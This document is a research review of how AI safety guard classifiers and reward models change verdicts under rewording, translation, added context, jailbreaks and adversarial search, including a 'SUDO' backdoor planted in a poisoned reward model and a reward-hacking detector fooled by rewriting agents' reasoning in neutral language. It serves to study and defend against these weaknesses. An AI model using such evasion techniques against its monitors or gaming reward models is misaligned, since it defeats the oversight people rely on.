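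| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.0 → 49.1 | 0.483 → 0.423 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

After training, all six guards flipped their verdicts less often on confidently unsafe answers in unseen styles, but three of the six flipped more often on confidently safe ones. Pinneri and Louizos's conclusion that the gains carry over to unseen styles therefore holds for all six guards only on the unsafe answers, and users who write in an unusual style could face more false alarms.

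Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The method sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a guard is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, the gap for that group is 0.20. Training reduced the error for both Llama Guards and, to a lesser extent, both ShieldGemmas. It raised the error for both Granite Guardians, which were the best calibrated before training. The largest reduction in the table is about 35%, although the paper's abstract gives 40%.

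Temperature scaling can improve a guard's calibration, but it doesn't prevent any flips at a threshold of 0.5. It divides the log-odds of every score by a constant and is unrelated to the temperature that controls sampling. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. No score can cross 0.5 this way, so no verdict changes, as the researchers acknowledge in their appendix. They also report that better calibration makes verdicts more stable. The flip rate in ShieldGemma's middle range did fall from 50% to 3% after scaling, but only because the rescaling moved answers from one range to another.

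### Rewording and translating a request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) includes the control that the other two studies lack. It tests guards for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to send an email or make a bank transfer. Before each call, the guard receives the user's request, a log of the agent's earlier actions and the proposed action, which it then allows or blocks. The test set has 1,220 such steps, 352 of them labelled unsafe, which come from 58 different requests.

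The study changed only the request and kept the log, action and label the same. It used six new English versions of each request: one with typing errors, four written by a language model in different styles, and one written by a person. It also used translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. As a placebo, it added a space at the end of the request and merged double spaces. The study tested nineteen guards, and those running on commercial services scored every step three times.

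Subtracting the placebo flip rate greatly reduces the measured effect of rewording. TS-Guard, a model built to check agents' actions, changed 5.9% of its verdicts on average when the English wording changed and 4.5% under the placebo, so rewording accounts for 1.4 points. The larger gpt-oss model changed about 13% of its verdicts after rewording and 12.7% under the placebo, so rewording accounts for very little of its flip rate.

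No general-purpose guard exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points when the English wording changed. Two of the four purpose-built agent guards did, ShieldAgent by 3.5 points and AgentDoG by 1.8.

Translation had a larger effect, which grew as the language became rarer. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average flip rate exceeded the placebo rate by 1.5 percentage points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, compared with 1.6% for the placebo. None of the researchers reads Swahili or Amharic, so they relied on two language models to check those translations, and some of the flips may reflect translation errors.

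A changed verdict doesn't always make a guard worse. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and 4–8 points fewer in every other language, while catching about as many unsafe steps. For Nemotron Nano 9B, a small general-purpose model, the catch rate for unsafe steps was 7.4 points lower in Amharic than in English. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead.

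The flips are also spread unevenly across requests. TS-Guard's average flip rate for Turkish was 9.3%, but when the researchers translated one request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish, the share of its 26 steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. A user who sent that request in Turkish would have found the agent almost unusable. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that the paper's margins of error are probably too narrow because the number of requests was small.

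The most stable guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, didn't change a single verdict when the researchers reworded or translated the request. All 3,660 of its verdicts on the original steps also stayed the same when they removed the request altogether, so on this test set its verdicts evidently depended only on the log and the proposed action. Its flip rate of zero therefore doesn't show how Gemini would handle rewording in a task where the request matters.

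Many of the logs restate the request in English, so a guard can often work out the task without the request itself. The researchers expected translating the request to cause the most trouble when the log had no such restatement, but for several guards, including TS-Guard, it caused more trouble when the log had one. The researchers suggest that these guards react to the mismatch between the translated request and its English restatement, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

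### Why the flip rates differ

The table lists the main results side by side.

| Change | Judged by the guard | Unit of counting | Control for noise | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages added | A user's query | Each query | None reported | 10.9% on harmful queries, about 14% on harmless ones |
| Answer paraphrased | The answer | Each set of paraphrases | None reported | 0.06–0.80% if confidently safe, 24–83% otherwise |
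| Request reworded in English | An agent's next action | Each step | Placebo | At most 1.4 points beyond placebo for general-purpose guards |
| Request translated | An agent's next action | Each step | Placebo | 1.5–4.4 points beyond placebo on average for guards under 13 billion parameters |

Much of the difference comes from how much of the guard's input changed and whether the guard needed the changed part. In the agent study, the request is often a small part of the input, and the log usually contains the same information as the request. Paraphrasing an answer rewrites all the text that the guard is supposed to judge. Adding five Wikipedia passages leaves the query intact but surrounds it with several times as much text, so the input is nearly identical only in that its harmfulness hasn't changed.

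She and colleagues tested guards from 2025 or earlier, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger included some commercial models from 2026. The larger gpt-oss model, which is in both studies, was among the most stable guards when judging queries with and without documents, but it changed 12.7% of its verdicts on agent steps when the only difference was a few spaces. Noise evidently depends on the task and perhaps on the server, so a placebo rate from one study can't be subtracted from a flip rate in another.

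All three studies sampled their changes rather than searching for the wording most likely to cause an error. Counting an answer as flipped if any paraphrase flips comes closest to a search, because it keeps the worst result out of several tries. That count is a reasonable estimate for a user who keeps rephrasing until the guard allows the request, but the rate per input is a better guide for a user who asks once.

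Flips under ordinary English rewording appear to be rare on average, at about one verdict in a hundred beyond noise for most general-purpose guards. That estimate comes from requests to agents, and guards that judge the reworded text directly could well do worse. The risk is concentrated in answers that the guard already considers doubtful or unsafe. Added context is a more serious problem. It changed about one verdict in nine on harmful queries. Most of that change was more than noise, and it mainly made the guards miss harmful requests. She and colleagues did not test the strongest 2026 models, so it is unclear whether those are just as sensitive to added documents.

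### New prompts and deliberate rewriting

Stable verdicts on paraphrases of familiar prompts are weak evidence of how a classifier will handle unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts, most of which were harmful requests in professional-sounding language. Accuracy was between 6.5 and 57.2 points lower on the new prompts for the nine guards listed. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The new prompts are different requests rather than rewordings of the old ones, so these drops are not flips.

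Part of the drop also comes from the new set having a smaller share of harmless prompts. More than a third of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are, so a guard that lets almost everything through scores much lower on the new set. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught only about 22% of harmful prompts overall and got about 25% of the new prompts right. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of harmful prompts overall, so most of its drop is not explained by the smaller share of harmless prompts.

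Young also varied the instructions that tell a guard how to classify. Across seven versions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1.0 point and the smaller ShieldGemma's by 20.7 points. The developer's wording can therefore matter as much as the user's.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) ran a test closer to deliberate evasion in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. Their small classifier examines the log of an AI agent's work and estimates the probability that the agent cheated to pass an automatic check. They took 30 logs of cheating that the classifier had caught and had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning in neutral technical language, leaving all commands unchanged. The classifier missed 7 of the rewritten logs, and its average estimate fell from 0.891 to 0.617. With only 30 logs, the true share of misses could be between about 12% and 41%. Removing or shuffling the markers that structure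 the logs had almost no effect.

Seven misses out of 30 is a far higher rate than ordinary rewording produced in the agent study, but the rewriting was designed to remove suspicious language and started only from logs that the classifier had caught. When Belenky and colleagues searched for weak points directly, replacing a single token in an artificial sequence raised the estimate from 0.003 to 0.877. Image guards are also vulnerable to deliberate searches. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made four of them reject harmless images in 78–84% of attempts, using changes too small for people to notice.

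## How often do reward models reverse a preference when only the wording changes?

In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that a single automatic paraphrase lowered the accuracy of seven leading reward models by 8 to 16 percentage points. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher reward. Other researchers repeatedly reworded both answers in a pair to try to reverse the ranking, and succeeded on 28–64% of the pairs that the models had ranked correctly. Because they searched for wordings that caused reversals, their result is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording reverses a preference.

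### An early test of the opposite error

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the first tests of consistency in reward models, which are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The test was designed to find invariance failures, in which the meaning changes and the model doesn't react. It uses pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

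The team drew the pairs automatically from four datasets, which cover question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing Twitter posts. It paired two prompts if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was between 0.75 and 0.90. The lower limit ensures that the prompts are similar, and the upper limit is meant to exclude prompts with the same meaning.

The test has two scores. Response consistency is the share of cases in which the model gives a prompt's own answer a higher reward than the partner prompt's answer. Instruction consistency is the share in which it gives an answer a higher reward with its own prompt than with the partner prompt. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, scored 53.6% and 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, scored 82.8% and 81.7%.

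The training method helps explain the poor result on instruction consistency. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't depend on how rewards for different prompts compare, and nothing in the training data pushes this score above 50%. The 53.6% result is more surprising, because that comparison has the same form as the training comparisons. A likely reason is that both answers in a training pair usually address the prompt, so a model can learn to rank them without checking whether they do.

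An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, since the same models ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. One replaces some training answers with versions that contain synonyms, and the other averages an answer's reward with the rewards of very similar training examples. Together they raised the two consistency scores to 57.3% and 54.1%. Training on examples in the same format as the test raised the consistency scores to 64.2% and 62.9%, but ordinary accuracy rose only to 76.6%. All these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about recent reward models.

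### Twenty-eight changes to the text

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of rewording itself. They started with RewardBench, a public collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and changed the texts in 28 ways that should leave the ranking the same. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, and a tilde marks the changed version, a robust reward model $R$ satisfies

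$$R(x, y_w) > R(x, y_l) \iff R(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) > R(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l)$$

The condition concerns the ranking of the two answers because some changes justify a different reward. Putting ten quotation marks around each answer makes both uglier to the same degree, which may justify lower rewards but not a different ranking.

The 28 changes fall into three groups:

- Nine controlled changes use fixed templates, which for example add quotation marks or a random web address, or encode the prompt in a simple cipher.
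- Ten naturalistic changes imitate noise that occurs in practice, such as paraphrases, typing errors and the mistakes of speech recognition.
- Nine targeted changes apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts.

The team tested ten of the best models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven output a reward, and three are language models that read both answers and name the better one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four models before and after eight of the changes. The starting values differ between rows because each change applies to a different part of the collection.

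| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around all texts | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
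| Better answer quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
| Formats of two mathematical answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Comment "bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| Comment "bad" in the correct program, "good" in the faulty one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

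A model that can't make sense of a text has to guess, so its accuracy should fall to about 50%. This is roughly what happened when the team replaced Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. A person sees no difference, but the model receives different characters and probably can't read many of the words. Accuracy far below 50% has to come from a cue that points to the wrong answer. The 8B model ranked 93% of the program pairs correctly without comments, and adding the word "bad" to both programs changed nothing. When the correct program was labelled "bad" and the faulty one "good", the model chose the faulty program in 78% of cases.

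Swapping the formats reveals a flaw in RewardBench. In all its mathematical pairs, the better answer puts the final result in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading, so a model can score well by preferring boxes. The drop from 95% to 73% suggests that the 8B model partly did this, while InternLM2 did not.

Wu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a chatbot to break its rules, and checked whether reward models still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. With one jailbreak, the accuracy of Meta's Self-taught Evaluator fell from 91% to 8%, while Skywork-Critic's fell only from 92% to 89%. Both models have 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

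### How much of the drop is due to wording

The paraphrases are closest to what the definition of a flip requires. Llama-3-70B reworded the prompt and both answers once, and nobody selected the results for causing errors. But accuracy only counts the net change, so a fall from 91% to 75% means that between 16% and 34% of the rankings changed:

$$\text{right to wrong} - \text{wrong to right} = 16\%, \qquad 0\% \le \text{wrong to right} \le 9\%$$

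The upper limit is 9% because the model initially ranked only 9% of the pairs wrongly. Wu and colleagues don't report how many individual rankings changed.

These rates are much higher than in the agent study, where ordinary English rewording changed roughly one verdict in a hundred more than noise did for most general-purpose guards. This is partly because a preference depends on two rewards, and rewording both answers changes both. Noise probably contributes little, because seven of the ten models compute a reward without sampling tokens, so their only noise comes from rounding.

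Some of the reversals may be justified, however. A language model that rewrites both a good and a bad answer may correct a mistake in the bad one or lose a detail from the good one. The team checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale. In one of its speech recognition examples, "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Dolphin in Shark", which doesn't answer a question about two animals. Another change encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places in the alphabet, but the printed instructions to the model give the shift as 13 places. If the experiment used these instructions, the low scores on this cipher are partly due to a mistake in the prompt.

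The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original texts lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench score may therefore not get the one that performs best on ordinary text.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of tone has a smaller effect. The study used a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained partly on a public Anthropic collection of 160,800 answer pairs. The researchers had a language model change the tone of a random 1% of these pairs and used embedding similarity to check that the meaning stayed the same. The reward model agreed with the human preference on 74% of the pairs in the whole collection and on 71% of the rewritten ones.

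Revel and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts before and after rewriting, to see which shifts in style went with new disagreements. Of the five features, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. (For the second case, the paper's text also refers to the preferred answer, but its formula uses the rejected one.) These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises the share to about 11.2%.

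The Anthropic collection also contains many pairs in which neither answer is clearly better. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. The two answers in a pair often get very similar rewards, so a small change in wording can reverse their order, and many of these reversals are arbitrary rather than wrong.

### Searching until the preference reverses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* counts a preference as reversed if even one rewording with the same meaning flips it, however rare such rewordings are, so its definition doesn't measure how often rewording reverses a preference.

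To find such a change, the experimenters calculate which words matter most to the reward model. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and the worse answer, the importance of a token $t_i$ is

$$\text{importance}(t_i) = \left\| \nabla_{\text{emb}(t_i)} (r_w - r_l) \right\|_2$$

The gradient measures how strongly the gap between the rewards responds to a tiny change in the token's embedding, and its $L_2$ norm reduces this to a single number. GPT-4o rewrites the text at the five most important positions in each answer while trying to keep the meaning. The program then recalculates the rewards and repeats the process until the ranking reverses or it has completed 15 rounds.

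A simpler procedure adds a warning to the better answer and a recommendation to the worse one. It tries five pairs of such phrases in order and stops at the first pair that reverses the ranking.

The table shows the percentage of correctly ranked pairs that each procedure reversed. The pairs come from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers.

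| Reward model | Anthropic: correct before | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases | TruthfulQA: correct before | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama, 8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver, 7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
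| Poisoned-Reward, 7B | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 63.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

Three of the models ranked fewer than a third of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly before any change, so their reversal rates on this dataset describe only that minority of pairs. Because these models usually preferred the wrong answer, they are poor examples of otherwise good models with a few failure regions.

None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary rewording causes a reversal, because the chance of at least one reversal grows with the number of attempts. The same is true when a guard's answer counts as flipped if any paraphrase flips it. If each rewording had a 3.5% chance of causing a reversal, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one in 41% of cases.

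The real rounds are not independent, because each one edits the result of the last and targets the most sensitive words. The calculation therefore doesn't estimate the natural rate either, but it shows that a 41% rate under search is compatible with a low rate per rewording. Testers don't need such a search for very short answers, because a computer can score every possible one-token answer.

The repeated editing also makes it harder to be sure that the meaning stayed the same, because fifteen small edits can add up to a large change. GPT-4o is instructed to preserve the meaning, but no step in the procedure checks whether it did.

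### Planted triggers are a different kind of failure

Security researchers planted the trigger word "SUDO" in Poisoned-Reward-7B, the last model in the table, by corrupting 10% of its training examples. In the tests for *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, adding the word reversed the model's preference on 92.5% of the correctly ranked Anthropic pairs and 96.9% of the TruthfulQA pairs, without any search.

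An accidental failure depends on the particular text, so a wording that reverses the preference on one pair may have no effect on another. The planted trigger works on nearly every pair because the corrupted examples taught the model to react to it. Its success rate measures how well the poisoning worked and can't be combined with the rates for paraphrases. The poisoned model was the hardest of the four to reverse with paraphrases or added phrases, so resistance to ordinary rewording doesn't show that a model is free of planted triggers. This experiment can't show how many publicly available reward models contain one.

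### Looking for unstable features inside the model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the reversals to features that help a reward model on its training data but change easily with the wording. The experimenters looked for these features in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer calculates for every token. Features are hard to read directly from this list because each one is spread over many numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many features.

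A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to untangle them. It converts the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$, here with 16,384 entries, and then reconstructs the hidden state from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $z$:

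$$\| h - \hat{h} \|^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1$$

The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so the network must represent each hidden state with only a few nonzero entries. Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognizable feature, such as a warning or a polite phrase. The experiments used a refined version of this design based on the same principle.

They averaged the entries over all tokens in each answer, took the difference between the two answers' averages, and trained a small classifier on it to tell reversed pairs from unchanged ones. For the 8B Skywork model, the classifier was right on 94.6% of the paraphrased Anthropic pairs. A classifier of the same design given the raw hidden states was right on 50.9%, about chance.

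The difference is impressive but hard to interpret. The classifier was distinguishing texts that GPT-4o had edited from texts it had not, and the paper describes no comparison with paraphrases that left the ranking intact. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4o's edits rather than instability. When Claude did the paraphrasing instead, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, which suggests that the editor's style matters a good deal. Accuracy fell less, from 93.9% to 83.1%, on phrases the classifier had not seen in training.

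The averaging may also favour the autoencoder. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for both tokens of the original answer, and +1 and −1 for the two tokens of the paraphrase. The raw average is 0 in both cases. If an autoencoder feature keeps the positive value and replaces the negative one with zero, its average is 0 for the original and 0.5 for the paraphrase. None of the other methods in the paper's comparison applies a step like this before averaging, so some of the autoencoder's advantage may come from this step and not from a better separation of features.

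### Repairing the reward without retraining

The experimenters used the autoencoder for two repairs that leave the reward model's own parameters unchanged. Feature steering identifies the 200 features whose average activity rises most in the reworded texts and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. Residual correction instead adds a learned number to the reward, which depends on all the features:

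$$R_{\text{corrected}}(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x, y)$$

Training adjusts $c$ so that reworded pairs return to the right order, while a penalty keeps the correction near zero for ordinary pairs.

The table gives the results for the 8B Skywork model on Anthropic pairs. The test covers only pairs whose ranking the search had reversed by rewording them, so the unrepaired model ranks 0% of the reworded versions and 100% of the original versions correctly. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of pairs that would have to be these reworded versions before the repair corrects more rankings than it breaks.

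| Change | Repair | Reworded pairs corrected | Original pairs still right | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Feature steering | 29.5% | 85.8% | 32% |
| Paraphrase | Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 23% |
| Added phrases | Feature steering | 25.2% | 83.9% | 39% |
| Added phrases | Residual correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | 5% |

For paraphrases, neither repair would give a net benefit unless reversals were very common. The break-even shares are probably overestimates, because the test used only original pairs that the search had managed to reverse, and their margins were probably small. Even so, a method that corrects 20–30% of the reversals is a weak defence. Residual correction is a much more convincing defence against added phrases, although it learned from the same five pairs of phrases used in the test. It still corrected 68.7% of the reversals caused by unseen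 phrases.

A control experiment also casts doubt on the explanation for paraphrases. Suppressing the 200 features the experimenters had identified in the poisoned model corrected 35.4% of the paraphrase reversals, while suppressing 200 random features corrected 34.8%. For the planted trigger, the figures were 95.1% and 14.1%. The method evidently found the features behind the trigger, but for paraphrases it did little better than random selection. The experimenters attribute this to the many small changes a paraphrase makes, which a fixed list of features captures only in part.

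### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues retrained the reward model. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer in the training data and added a penalty for giving the two versions different scores. If $s$ is the score that people gave the answer $y$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase, training minimizes the average of

$$(R(x, y) - s)^2 + \alpha \, (R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y}))^2$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 10. Suppose people scored an answer 4, and the model scores it 4 and its paraphrase 3. The first term is 0 and the second is 10. If the model scores both versions 3.5, the total is 0.25. The loss here is lower when both versions get the same slightly wrong score than when only the original is scored correctly. The first term rules out the trivial solution of giving every answer the same score.

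The team compared this regularised model with one trained the standard way and one trained on the paraphrases as extra examples with the same score. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original RewardBench pairs and, after the arrow, on the changed versions.

| Type of prompt | Standard | Extra examples | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
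| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The regularised model had the smallest drop for every type of prompt, but a small drop can mean that a model started with lower accuracy. On Safety prompts, it lost 5.8 points and the standard model lost 9.2, but the standard model was still more accurate after the changes, at 75.3% against 73.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had no safety examples in its training data from which to learn robustness. Developers should therefore compare accuracy after the changes as well as the size of the drop.

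On Chat Hard, a set of conversations whose answers differ only subtly, the regularised model scores 3.6 points higher on the changed texts but 4.2 points lower on the original ones. It is the better choice only if more than about 54% of the texts it judges resemble the changed ones. The team argues that the original scores are inflated, because reward models have adapted to quirks of the benchmark such as boxed results, and that the changed texts are a fairer test. That is plausible, but changes such as ciphers and misleading code comments are hardly typical of ordinary use.

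Wu and colleagues stress that training on paraphrases also helped with other changes. On Chat Hard, it helped only with the other changes. The average drop they caused fell from 17.1 points for the standard model to 8.9 for the regularised one, while the drop caused by paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.4. On Safety prompts, the paraphrase drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.9. Language models also gave better answers when the team used the regularised model to select or train on their outputs.

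### Editing the part that computes the reward

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models prefer answers that look good but are worse. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. Of these, 784 cover law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for those pairs, and GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to have one specific flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark.

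These pairs differ in substance, so a reward model's preference for the flawed answer is an invariance failure, not a flip under rewording. The pairs are useful for testing fixes for flips, since a reward model that ignores all small changes would fail them.

Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters ranked between 67.5% and 84.1% of the test pairs correctly. Each did poorly on at least one type of flaw. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs where the flawed answer had its caveats removed. Larger models were not reliably better. A model with 20 billion parameters scored 79.9%, while one with 3 billion scored 82.8%.

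The repair uses the fact that many reward models calculate the reward in a simple last step. They multiply each number in the final hidden state $h$ by a weight and add up the results, so $r = w \cdot h$. The list of weights $w$ is called the reward head. Liu and colleagues take the training pairs that fool the model, subtract the hidden state of the good answer from that of the flawed one, and average the differences for each type of flaw. Each average is a direction in which the hidden state moves when the model falls for that flaw. The method then removes the part of $w$ that points in these directions:

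$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that picks out that part, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the first for polished style and the second for correctness, and the weights are (2, 1). A correct but plain answer with the state (0, 1) gets a reward of 1, and a polished but wrong one with the state (1, 0) gets 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit changes the weights to (0, 1), so the correct answer gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0.

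In the experiments, the best $\alpha$ was always between 1.10 and 2.50. Values above 1 turn the reward for the feature into a penalty. At 2.50, the edited head penalizes the feature 1.5 times as strongly as the original rewarded it. A penalty can wrongly lower the scores of good answers that share the feature.

The edit raised the share of correct rankings from 62.3% to 86.2% on the types of flaw it targeted, averaged over the eight models in the paper's main results. (The introduction gives a gain of 21.1 points, which doesn't match these results.) The better of two retraining methods that used the same examples reached 69.6%. The edit needed only the few of the roughly 157 professional training pairs that the model ranked incorrectly.

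On the types of flaw that weren't targeted, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of the eight models and rose for the other five. On RM-Bench, a separate benchmark that includes code and mathematics, seven models improved on average across subjects. However, one of those seven rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics.

### Teaching the model which differences count

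*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that tries to reduce both kinds of error. A language model first lists the properties that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The paper calls these causal attributes, to distinguish them from features like length and formatting that merely tend to accompany good answers. The language model then writes two kinds of additional training examples.

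Each causal example improves or worsens an answer in one of these properties and changes as little else as possible. The reward model has to learn to give the better version a higher reward. Each neutral example puts a pair of answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labeled a tie, and the reward model should give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means equal rewards.

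The neutral examples also address the weakness that Shen and colleagues found. One answer is clearly preferred over the other under their original question, but the two tie under a different question, so a reward model can't fit both labels without taking the question into account. A rule such as "prefer the longer answer" fails on the neutral examples, so nobody has to identify length as a problem in advance.

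To save effort, the team keeps only the additional examples on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. Srivastava and colleagues report gains over other training methods of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, although the paper gives 4.5% elsewhere. The gains reached 13.2% on safety prompts and 7.2% on reasoning. They also report that their model was more robust than its competitors on reWordBench's altered texts. The method depends on the language model's judgement of what makes an answer good. If the language model leaves out a property that matters to people, no causal example will train the reward model to detect it, and the neutral examples may even train the reward model to ignore it.

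## Why do wrong answers lie so close to ordinary inputs?

Researchers have proposed several causes for failure regions: the way networks add up numbers, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, gaps in the training data, features that predict well but change easily, and the way language models split text into tokens. More than one can contribute. It matters which one causes the most failures, because developers could do something about the other causes but not about a limit set by geometry. Most of the evidence comes from images or artificial data, where distances are easy to define.

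### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on a linear score, which multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

If no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$, the score increases most when every coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Each move then raises the score or leaves it unchanged, and the total increase is $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

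Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates and every weight is +1 or −1. Shifting each coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moves the score by 100. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$. The ratio of the two effects is the square root of the number of coordinates, so it would be only 10 for an input with 100 coordinates. This fits the earlier observation that random noise rarely causes the errors that a deliberate search finds easily.

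Whether a shift of 100 changes the verdict depends on the margin, which is the distance between the input's score and the threshold. If ordinary inputs have margins of about 3,000, the verdict stays the same. The argument therefore also depends on typical margins being small compared with the number of coordinates.

Deep networks aren't linear, but over very short distances their scores change almost linearly, with the gradient taking the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s, and its accuracy collapsed when every pixel was changed slightly, which fits the linear explanation.

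Linearity can't be the whole explanation. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network that squares sums of its inputs, a design well suited to the task they gave it. The network had no errors after training on 50 million examples, but after training on one million it had errors close to ordinary inputs, even though it made none on 20 million random test points.

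### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer and colleagues chose an artificial task because they could calculate its answer exactly. The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A perfect classifier only has to measure how far the point is from the centre.

The team also trained an ordinary network on this task with 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that each point remained a real example of its class. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

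Concentration of measure explains how errors can be both rare and close to ordinary inputs. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that isn't extremely small. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, whichever direction one picks as north.

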